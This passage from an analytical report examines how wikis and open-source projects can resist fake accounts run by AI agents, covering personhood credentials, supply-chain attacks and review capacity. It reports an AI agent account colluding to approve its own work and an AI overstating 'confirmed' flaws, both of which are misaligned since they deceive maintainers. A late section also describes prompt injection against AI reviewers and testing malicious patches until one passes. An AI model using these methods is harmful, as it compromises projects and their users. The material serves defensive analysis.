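| Basis of the check | What limits a person to one credential | How an operator can get more | Who is likely to miss out |
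|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | The state's own records | Recruit document holders, or use stolen papers where checks are weak | People without papers or a suitable phone |
| Iris scan | A comparison with earlier scans | Pay people to enrol and hand over the credential | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one |
| Simultaneous meetings | Nobody can be in two places at once | Pay people to attend | People who can't travel or are working at the time |
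| Social graph | Members' knowledge of one another | Enrol through separate social circles, or befriend members | People who know no members |

There seems to be no published trial of proof of personhood on Wikipedia or in a large open-source project. Idena is the closest thing to a field test in an open community, and its members had a financial reason to cheat. World has partnered mostly with companies. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, names Zoom, Tinder and Docusign as partners.

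### What the credential limits

A personhood credential limits how many accounts an operator can run for each person they recruit. If a community accepts m issuers and allows k accounts for each credential, an operator with R recruits can run at most R × m × k accounts. Ten recruits who each enrol with three issuers could supply 30 accounts, even if each credential allows only one. The limit holds only if every issuer is honest and gives each person only one credential.

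Accepting several issuers gives honest people a choice, but it also lets operators get more accounts from each recruit. Adler and colleagues think a small number of issuers is an acceptable compromise. They also suggest combining issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents, so that few people can get both credentials.

The credential doesn't show who is using an account. Alice can enrol honestly, open an account and give an AI agent the password. Adler and colleagues accept that this can happen and argue that one account does less damage than many. Porcelli's design deliberately allows it, since people may want software to act for them, and counts the software's activity against its owner's allowance. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) says the guarantees of such systems hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials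 and automated agents can't generate them.

AI agents may be able to recruit people without their operator's help. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 paid tasks posted over 14 days on a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. At least 99 came through channels meant for software. Some tasks involved credential fraud, impersonation, or getting past login checks.

### The price of swinging a 30-person discussion

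Suppose a community allows one account per credential, and 30 real people discuss a proposal there. Of these, 18 oppose it and 12 support it. An operator who wants the proposal to pass needs seven fake supporters for a simple majority, or 24 for two-thirds, and must recruit a person for each one.

Reported prices vary widely. The 2023 figure was $30, and Porcelli gives a median of $25 for tasks on the marketplace where agents hire people. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* describes a screenshot, shared by the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT, of verified World accounts on sale for as little as $0.50, though the screenshot doesn't show that the accounts worked.

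| Price per recruit | Seven votes | 24 votes |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 (ZachXBT's screenshot) | $3.50 | $12 |
| $25 (median marketplace task) | $175 | $600 |
| $30 (reported price in 2023) | $210 | $720 |

Even the highest total is small for a company that wants a flattering article. Proof of personhood would still raise the price of an account, since DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a shop selling ordinary Gmail accounts from about $1.37 each. The total also rises with the size of the vote. Overcoming a 10,000-vote lead at $30 per vote would cost about $300,000 and involve at least 10,000 people, any of whom might expose the scheme. But most open communities make decisions in much smaller groups.

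Wikipedia weighs arguments rather than counting votes, which would make the seven accounts less useful. But agents could post a different, well-sourced argument from each account, and the credential would make the accounts look more like seven independent people than they do now.

The operator's costs also depend on how often people must show the credential. Under the earlier estimate, 20 agent-run personas cost $27,720 over two years. Buying 20 credentials once for $30 each would add $600, or about 2%. If each recruit had to prove possession every month and charged $25 each time, the operator would pay another $12,000, or 43%. Honest members would have to complete the same monthly check, though it might take only a few seconds on a phone.

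People would be less willing to sell their credentials if they were useful for many things, such as banking and dating, but they could still rent them out. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass a check and then hand the account to an AI, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots.

### How North Korean workers passed identity checks

Employers check new staff far more thoroughly than a volunteer project could, but North Korean IT workers have passed those checks under other people's names. KnowBe4, an American security training company, said in July 2024 that it had hired one as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The worker used a real American's stolen identity and a photo altered with AI, so the background check found nothing wrong.

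A year later, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities to get work at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. She kept the companies' laptops at her home, which made the workers appear to be in the United States.

A well-run credential would have made this scheme harder. A thief who knows someone's name and date of birth still doesn't have the key on that person's phone, and in-person enrolment would stop most thieves from getting a credential in that person's name first. But neither safeguard would stop a willing helper from enrolling and lending out their phone, and the Arizona case shows that foreign operators can find local helpers.

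The scheme brought in about $55,000 per company, enough to pay for helpers. Control of software as widely used as xz could be worth far more to a government. Whoever ran the Jia Tan account would have needed only one credential, and if that was one person, they could have used their own.

### Editors at risk from governments

Wikipedia's editors include people whose governments might imprison them for what they write. Supporters of personhood credentials argue that the credentials protect these editors better than ordinary identity checks do, because neither the issuer nor the site can connect an account to a name. Adler and colleagues fear that without such a tool, websites overwhelmed by AI will demand full identification.

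Even with the cryptography, Porcelli notes, a state that runs an issuer or can obtain its records may know who has enrolled and how often they renew. If only Wikipedia administrators needed a certain credential, holding it would reveal that someone was an administrator. The state could also compare the time of a renewal with the time of a visit. A widely used credential, renewed well before use, would reduce both risks. Connecting through Tor would hide the user's network address.

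A seized phone could also become evidence. Anyone with Alice's private key can recalculate her number for Wikipedia, so police who had both her phone and Wikipedia's stored numbers could find her account. Wikipedia would have to guard these numbers as carefully as CheckUser data. It deletes CheckUser data after 90 days, but it couldn't do the same with these numbers if it wanted bans to last.

Wikipedia also lets people keep a second account for privacy, and a limit of one account would force them to give it up. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site could allow each person, say, three verified accounts without being able to link them. But this would also help the operator in the earlier example, who could then get seven votes from three recruits for $90.

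Even a technically flawless system can frighten people out of contributing. An editor in an authoritarian country has to trust cryptography that few people can check, on a phone that the government may already monitor. Readers may also start to dismiss anyone without a credential as probably a bot, which would put pressure on the people with the best reasons not to get one.

### Exclusion and the power of issuers

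About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees often have trouble getting or keeping one. The EU's wallets would also leave out most people who live elsewhere, though Wikipedia and open-source projects have contributors all over the world. Accepting other issuers would let more people in, and a scheme based on scans or social ties could reach some people without papers. But an operator can try to deceive each extra issuer.

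An issuer could also cheat by creating credentials for people who don't exist. A government that wanted to influence Wikipedia could give its own agents 1,000 credentials, and the proofs would all be valid. Douceur argued that a network needs a trusted authority, but the authority itself could be the attacker. Audits might expose the fraud, and a community could stop accepting the issuer's credentials, but that would also shut out the issuer's honest users.

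Issuers can abuse real people too. A state can prevent someone from renewing their credential by cancelling their identity data. In Porcelli's design, that person could continue only until their remaining tokens expired. A private company may change its rules, raise its prices or go out of business.

World raises further concerns because it is tied to a cryptocurrency and has paid people to enrol. EPIC's *Paying for Iris Scans* argues that most consumers don't read privacy policies and couldn't understand them if they did. If so, people who enrol for the money may not know what they have agreed to. Biometric Update reported that the Philippine privacy regulator ordered World's developer in October 2025 to stop processing data there, and that World said it would appeal. World can answer that it deletes the images from its scanners and has published their design, but Adler and colleagues say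 that publishing a design doesn't fully settle whether each device follows it. People whose iris data leaks can't replace it as they would a password.

Another danger is that a community might introduce checks for votes, then extend them to editing and finally to reading. Porcelli's proposal already covers reading, although it is meant to let people read anonymously. Once most people carry a credential, a website can ask for it with little effort.

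### Credentials for votes or high privileges only

Making credentials optional would meet many of these objections. Adler and colleagues say that exclusion is less likely if people need a credential only for extra features. Anyone could still correct an article, join a discussion or send a patch, and the community would ask for a credential only before holding a binding vote or granting powerful access.

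Proof of personhood works better for votes. The phone can combine its secret with the name of a particular vote, instead of the name of the site, to produce a number for that vote alone. The community can then reject a second ballot from the same credential without linking the person's accounts or keeping a permanent number for them. This would suit large secret ballots, such as elections to Wikipedia's arbitration committee, where buying enough votes would be expensive. People who can't safely get a credential could still contribute and argue, but they would lose their vote unless the community accepted another form of proof.

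The case is harder for administrators and maintainers, who can do the most damage but are also the people a hostile government would most like to identify. A credential would stop one person from holding several administrator accounts and make it harder for someone who had lost the role to return under a new name. It would not distinguish an honest candidate from an operator who wants one privileged account and can present a valid credential.

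## Can a community judge the work without knowing the contributor?

A community can judge most contributions without knowing who sent them, but it can't decide whom to trust with its most powerful access in the same way. Fake identities gain little when acceptance depends on checks that other accounts can't help a contribution pass, which is Sybil tolerance in practice. For example, praise from twenty fake accounts won't fix a patch that fails its tests or add a missing fact to a book that an article cites.

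curl's developers plan their defences along these lines. Stenberg, in *Don’t trust, verify*, lists the attacks they prepare for, starting with a skilled, friendly Jia Tan who is already on the team. The list also includes an honest member whom somebody blackmails and one who simply makes a mistake. Many of the same checks apply to all three, so the project doesn't first have to work out which of them it is dealing with.

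### Tests that run before anyone reviews

curl runs more than 200 automated test jobs on every proposed change, and Stenberg writes that nobody needs to spend time on a pull request until it passes them all. The jobs build curl in many configurations, look for memory errors, and make parts of the program fail on purpose to see how the rest copes. A flood of broken patches therefore mostly uses up computing time.

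Tests like these would probably not have stopped the xz backdoor, because the altered library still compressed files correctly. A half-second delay exposed it, but the delay was in OpenSSH, a separate program that xz's own tests would not normally run. Stenberg (2026) began publishing automated speed measurements of curl, taken every 20 minutes. A Linux distribution that timed remote logins in a similar way might have caught the delay, if the results had gone to someone other than Jia Tan.

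A capable agent can run public tests privately and revise its patch until it passes, so the tests are much better at filtering out careless work than malicious work.

### Two approvals and narrow permissions

Some projects require two established maintainers other than the author to approve each change. How well this resists fakes depends on who chooses the reviewers. Suppose three of a project's ten maintainers are fake. If one of them writes a change and can choose the reviewers, it can pick the other two, who will approve the change. If software picks two of the remaining nine at random, the chance that both are fake is one in 36.

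This rule alone would probably not have stopped the xz backdoor. The project had too few active maintainers, and Jia Tan was one of them. Even an outside reviewer couldn't have read the hidden code or seen the build instruction that was only in the release package.

Projects can limit what each person or program is allowed to do. If someone other than Jia Tan had built xz's releases from the public code, Jia Tan would have had to put the extra instruction in that code, where people had a better chance of noticing it, rather than only in the release package. A separate builder would probably have stopped the attack in the form it took, but left Lasse Collin with more of the work.

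Permissions matter for automated testing too, because a project that tests a stranger's patch is running a stranger's code. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes an attack on Datadog, a software-monitoring company, in February 2026. An account that claimed to be an AI agent exploited a flaw in one of the company's automated workflows. Datadog's AI reviewer raised an alarm 33 seconds after the first malicious pull request, but the workflow had tried to run the attacker's command 16 seconds before the alarm. That attempt failed, but a second one 18 minutes later succeeded. The attacker added a harmless side branch, but Datadog's rules prevented changes to the main code or the labels that mark releases, and the workflow had no access to critical passwords.

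### Rebuilding a release from public code

A release is reproducible if anyone who follows the same steps gets an identical file. The curl project provides a short script that rebuilds a release from the public code and compares the result with the published file. According to the project, this lets users check that Stenberg, who makes the releases, hasn't infected one, deliberately or by accident.

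Of all these safeguards, this one would have had the best chance of stopping the xz backdoor, because it would have exposed the extra build instruction. But somebody would have had to make the comparison, since rebuilding the software from Jia Tan's package would only have reproduced the backdoor. When curl introduced its script, Stenberg (2024) asked in *Verifying reproducible curl builds* whether anyone checked the releases and answered "Probably not". A distribution could solve this by running the comparison automatically on every new version.

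An attacker who expects the comparison can put the whole attack in the public code. curl therefore also bans binary files that could hide malicious code. Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder* reports that the project has reduced the encoded data in its tests for the same reason. A complete ban would be difficult for a compression project, which needs damaged files for testing. It could instead build its releases on a machine without access to the test files.

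Stenberg (2024) explains in *Verified curl* that a signature shows that a release comes from the holder of the same key as earlier releases and that nobody changed it on the way to the user. Signing releases would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because Jia Tan held a trusted key.

### Shai-Hulud and accounts that were already trusted

Knowing a contributor isn't enough either, as the Shai-Hulud worm shows. This self-spreading malware first appeared in September 2025 and mainly affects npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. According to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026), attackers usually start by deceiving a real maintainer or exploiting a weakness in how that maintainer's project publishes releases. They then publish malware through the project's normal release system. When other developers install the package, the malware searches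 their machines for publishing keys and passwords, which can give it access to more packages.

Vouching and proof of personhood would do little here, because the accounts belong to real people with honest histories. A variant called ChainDrop spread in August 2026 from the GitHub accounts behind several popular libraries. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's article from the same day was titled *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. By either count, a few trusted accounts gave the attackers a reach that no new account could have had.

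Another variant, Mini Shai-Hulud, got past several recommended protections at once when it infected packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* says that every maintainer used two-factor login and that the project had replaced its long-lived publishing key with a safer method. The attackers abused the release system itself rather than stealing credentials, so the malicious packages carried valid records of where they came from. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* cites the security company StepSecurity's explanation that such a record confirms which system built a package, but not that the system was working properly.

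Requiring a second maintainer to approve each publication might have stopped this, as long as the approval came from outside the compromised system. Narrower permissions would at least reduce how many other packages a worm could reach from each victim.

### Waiting before users install

Waiting to install a new release gives others time to find problems in it, if the wait is long enough. Andres Freund published his warning 34 days after the first backdoored xz release and 20 days after the second, so a two-week wait would have failed in both cases. A 45-day wait would have protected the people who followed it, but only because Freund was already running the new version, and nobody would find such problems if everyone waited.

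Shorter delays should work better against worms, because malware that takes over hundreds of packages at once is hard to miss.

Delays also hold back repairs. A curl release planned for 14 October 2026 was due to fix 22 security flaws, one of them serious. Users who waited 45 days to install it would have stayed exposed after the flaws became public. Projects therefore need an exception for urgent fixes, which an attacker can try to use. The people who emailed the OpenJS Foundation in 2024 claimed their update was urgent.

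### Sources, reversals and arguments on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's closest equivalent to a software test is its requirement for checkable sources. An editor who adds a disputed claim has to cite a published source that supports it, and anyone can look the source up. If the source doesn't support the claim, agreement from ten accounts doesn't make up for that.

Wikipedia also keeps every earlier version of an article, so any editor can undo a bad edit in seconds. Mistakes therefore do much less harm than in software, where a bad release may already have run on people's computers. But someone has to notice the edit first, and the rewrite of Amish Shah's article lasted about two and a half weeks. Wikipedia also normally limits each person to three reversals on a page in 24 hours, but an operator with five undetected accounts could make 15, which helps in a fight over reversals.

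On some disputed articles, readers don't see changes by new or unregistered editors until a trusted volunteer accepts them. This "pending changes" system catches obvious vandalism, but an AI agent can soon get past it, because an account on English Wikipedia usually skips the check once it is four days old and has made ten edits.

Editors are supposed to settle discussions by weighing the arguments, so an argument that 20 accounts repeat should count about as much as one that a single account makes. This rule protects best against fake accounts that have only a weak argument. When both sides have reasonable arguments, the number of supporters on each side can still influence the result, and fake accounts can add to that number.

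### What it costs to check a citation

Requiring sources can create a lot of work, as Wiki Education found. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that staff ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through an AI-text detector, which flagged 178. Only 7% of the flagged articles contained invented sources, the problem staff had expected. More than two-thirds had a less obvious problem, which was that they cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information in the text. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

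About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing the 178 articles. Assuming this meant eight people working 80 hours each, each article took about three and a half hours. Wiki Education concluded that checking AI-written articles takes its staff far longer than researching and writing them would. The articles date from 2022 to mid-2025, and newer models probably cite sources more accurately, but a reviewer still has to open the sources to check whether the citations are accurate.

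Reviewers can save time by checking a random sample of claims. If 60% of an article's claims are unsupported, a reviewer who checks three at random has about a 94% chance of finding at least one. But a careful operator might plant one false claim among 39 good ones, and the same reviewer would find it only 7.5% of the time.

Another option is to make contributors do more of the work of verification. Wiki Education requires students to quote the passage behind each flagged claim, so reviewers can compare the claim with the quotation instead of searching the whole source. AI agents can supply quotations too, and if the quotations are genuine and support the text, Wikipedia benefits whoever sent them. Reviewers still have to confirm that each quotation is real, which is hard when the source is a rare book. Wiki Education is looking for a way to automate the comparison of claims with sources.

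### When submissions outnumber reviewing hours

The number of submissions a project can review each week is its reviewers' total available hours divided by the hours each submission takes. If three maintainers each have ten hours a week, they can review 60 submissions at half an hour each, but only 15 at two hours each.

Kai Gritun opened about 50 pull requests a week, spread over many projects. The table shows how much review a single project would need if agents sent it requests at that pace. The calculation uses an illustrative 70% rejection rate for automated tests.

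| Weekly arrivals | Left after tests | Review at half an hour each | Review at two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, from one agent | 15 | 7.5 hours | 30 hours |
| 1,000, from 20 agents | 300 | 150 hours | 600 hours |

With 20 agents, the tests would have to reject 94% of requests before the maintainers could review the rest in 30 hours, at half an hour per request. The maintainers would then have no time for anyone else.

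curl has already come close to its limit with security reports, which tests can't filter as easily. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, wrote that more than one a day was arriving, four to five times the rate in 2024, and that most of Stenberg's working time went on them. At the two to eight hours per report that Christopher Robinson suggested, seven reports would take between 14 and 56 hours a week. In July, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month. Maintainers rested and used some of the time to review pull requests that had been waiting, though Stenberg couldn't yet tell whether attackers had benefited from the break.

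Sharing review time equally between accounts would make the problem worse. If ten honest newcomers and 50 fakes divided 30 hours equally, the fakes would get 25 of them. A project could instead set aside ten hours for all newcomers to share. This would protect the other 20 hours however many fakes there were, but the honest newcomers would get less than two hours between them.

Paying reviewers would help, but authors writing for the ACM, a computing society, warn that many projects have no reliable funding for maintenance (reported in Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang suggests that outside contributors share the reviewing and get credit for it. This could let fake contributors approve one another's work, as Mythos 5's second account tried to do. To prevent this, maintainers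 could ignore outsiders' approvals and use only evidence they can quickly check, such as a test that reproduces a bug.

### What AI reviewers can take over

AI can do much of the first reading, but recent results suggest that people still have to check its conclusions. In November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft reported on Codename MDASH, a pilot that looked for security flaws in six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports.

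商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how an AI model scanned the code, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each flaw and worked out a fix. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws and released 14 of the fixes. A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects, said the bottleneck was now maintainers' limited time to fix flaws rather than the work of finding them.

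The human checks took about two days per project. That is about one hour per report if it means one researcher's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days. The pilot therefore moved work from maintainers to paid specialists, whom most projects don't have. It also looked for flaws in existing code, so it provides little evidence about how well AI would spot a disguised backdoor.

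curl's experience is similar. Its maintainers use AI tools to review pull requests alongside people, and Stenberg says the tools regularly find problems that would otherwise get through. But when Mythos reported five "confirmed" security flaws in curl, the security team spent hours reducing them to one. In another set of 45 AI findings, Stenberg (2026) counted 36 ordinary bugs, and about 11% were real vulnerabilities. One finding was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. A maintainer who accepted AI suggestions automatically would have made curl less safe.

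### How attackers can influence an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer reads text that an attacker may have written, and that text can contain instructions meant for the reviewer. The account that attacked Datadog also tried this twice on an AI assistant that sorted the company's bug reports. The assistant recognised and ignored both attempts, but Hamsen and colleagues warn that even modern models remain vulnerable. They recommend giving such tools as few powers as possible and treating their answers as untrusted.

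If a project uses a publicly available AI reviewer, an operator can also test different versions of a malicious patch on it privately and submit only one that passes. If the reviewer caught 90% of such patches and its mistakes were independent, an operator who tried 20 versions would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that passed. Adding more reviewers based on the same model would help little, because they would probably miss the same patches.

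Projects can reduce both risks by turning an AI reviewer's findings into fixed rules. In a 2026 presentation, GitHub described AI findings as sometimes brilliant and sometimes hallucinated, and proposed turning the best into permanent searches that run the same way on every project. Instructions in a patch can't make such a search ignore a match. However, an operator can still test patches against a public search before submitting them, and the search finds only the kinds of flaw that somebody has already described.

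### Harm that passes every check

The main objection to judging only the work is that harmful contributions can look like good ones. The University of Minnesota's hypocrite commits each fixed a real bug while helping to create a security flaw. curl's list of threats includes a slower version, in which a stranger sends a series of apparent bug fixes that together create a backdoor. Each patch could pass review because the patches are dangerous only in combination.

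Wikipedia has a similar problem with selective facts. An agent could add ten true, well-sourced criticisms to a politician's article over six months and never add anything favourable. A reviewer who checked each claim would find nothing wrong. Only someone who looked at the whole article, or at all of the account's edits, would notice the slant.

A project also can't decide who should hold the strongest powers just by reviewing people's work. Somebody has to control the publishing keys, approve urgent fixes and block abusive editors. Past patches show that a person is capable, but not how they will use a key next year. Dividing the powers helps, because an attacker then needs several people to cooperate. But requiring two people's approval works only if they really are two people, which is Douceur's problem again. The problem is smaller here, because the project might need to know only five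 or ten people well, instead of everyone who has ever sent it a patch.
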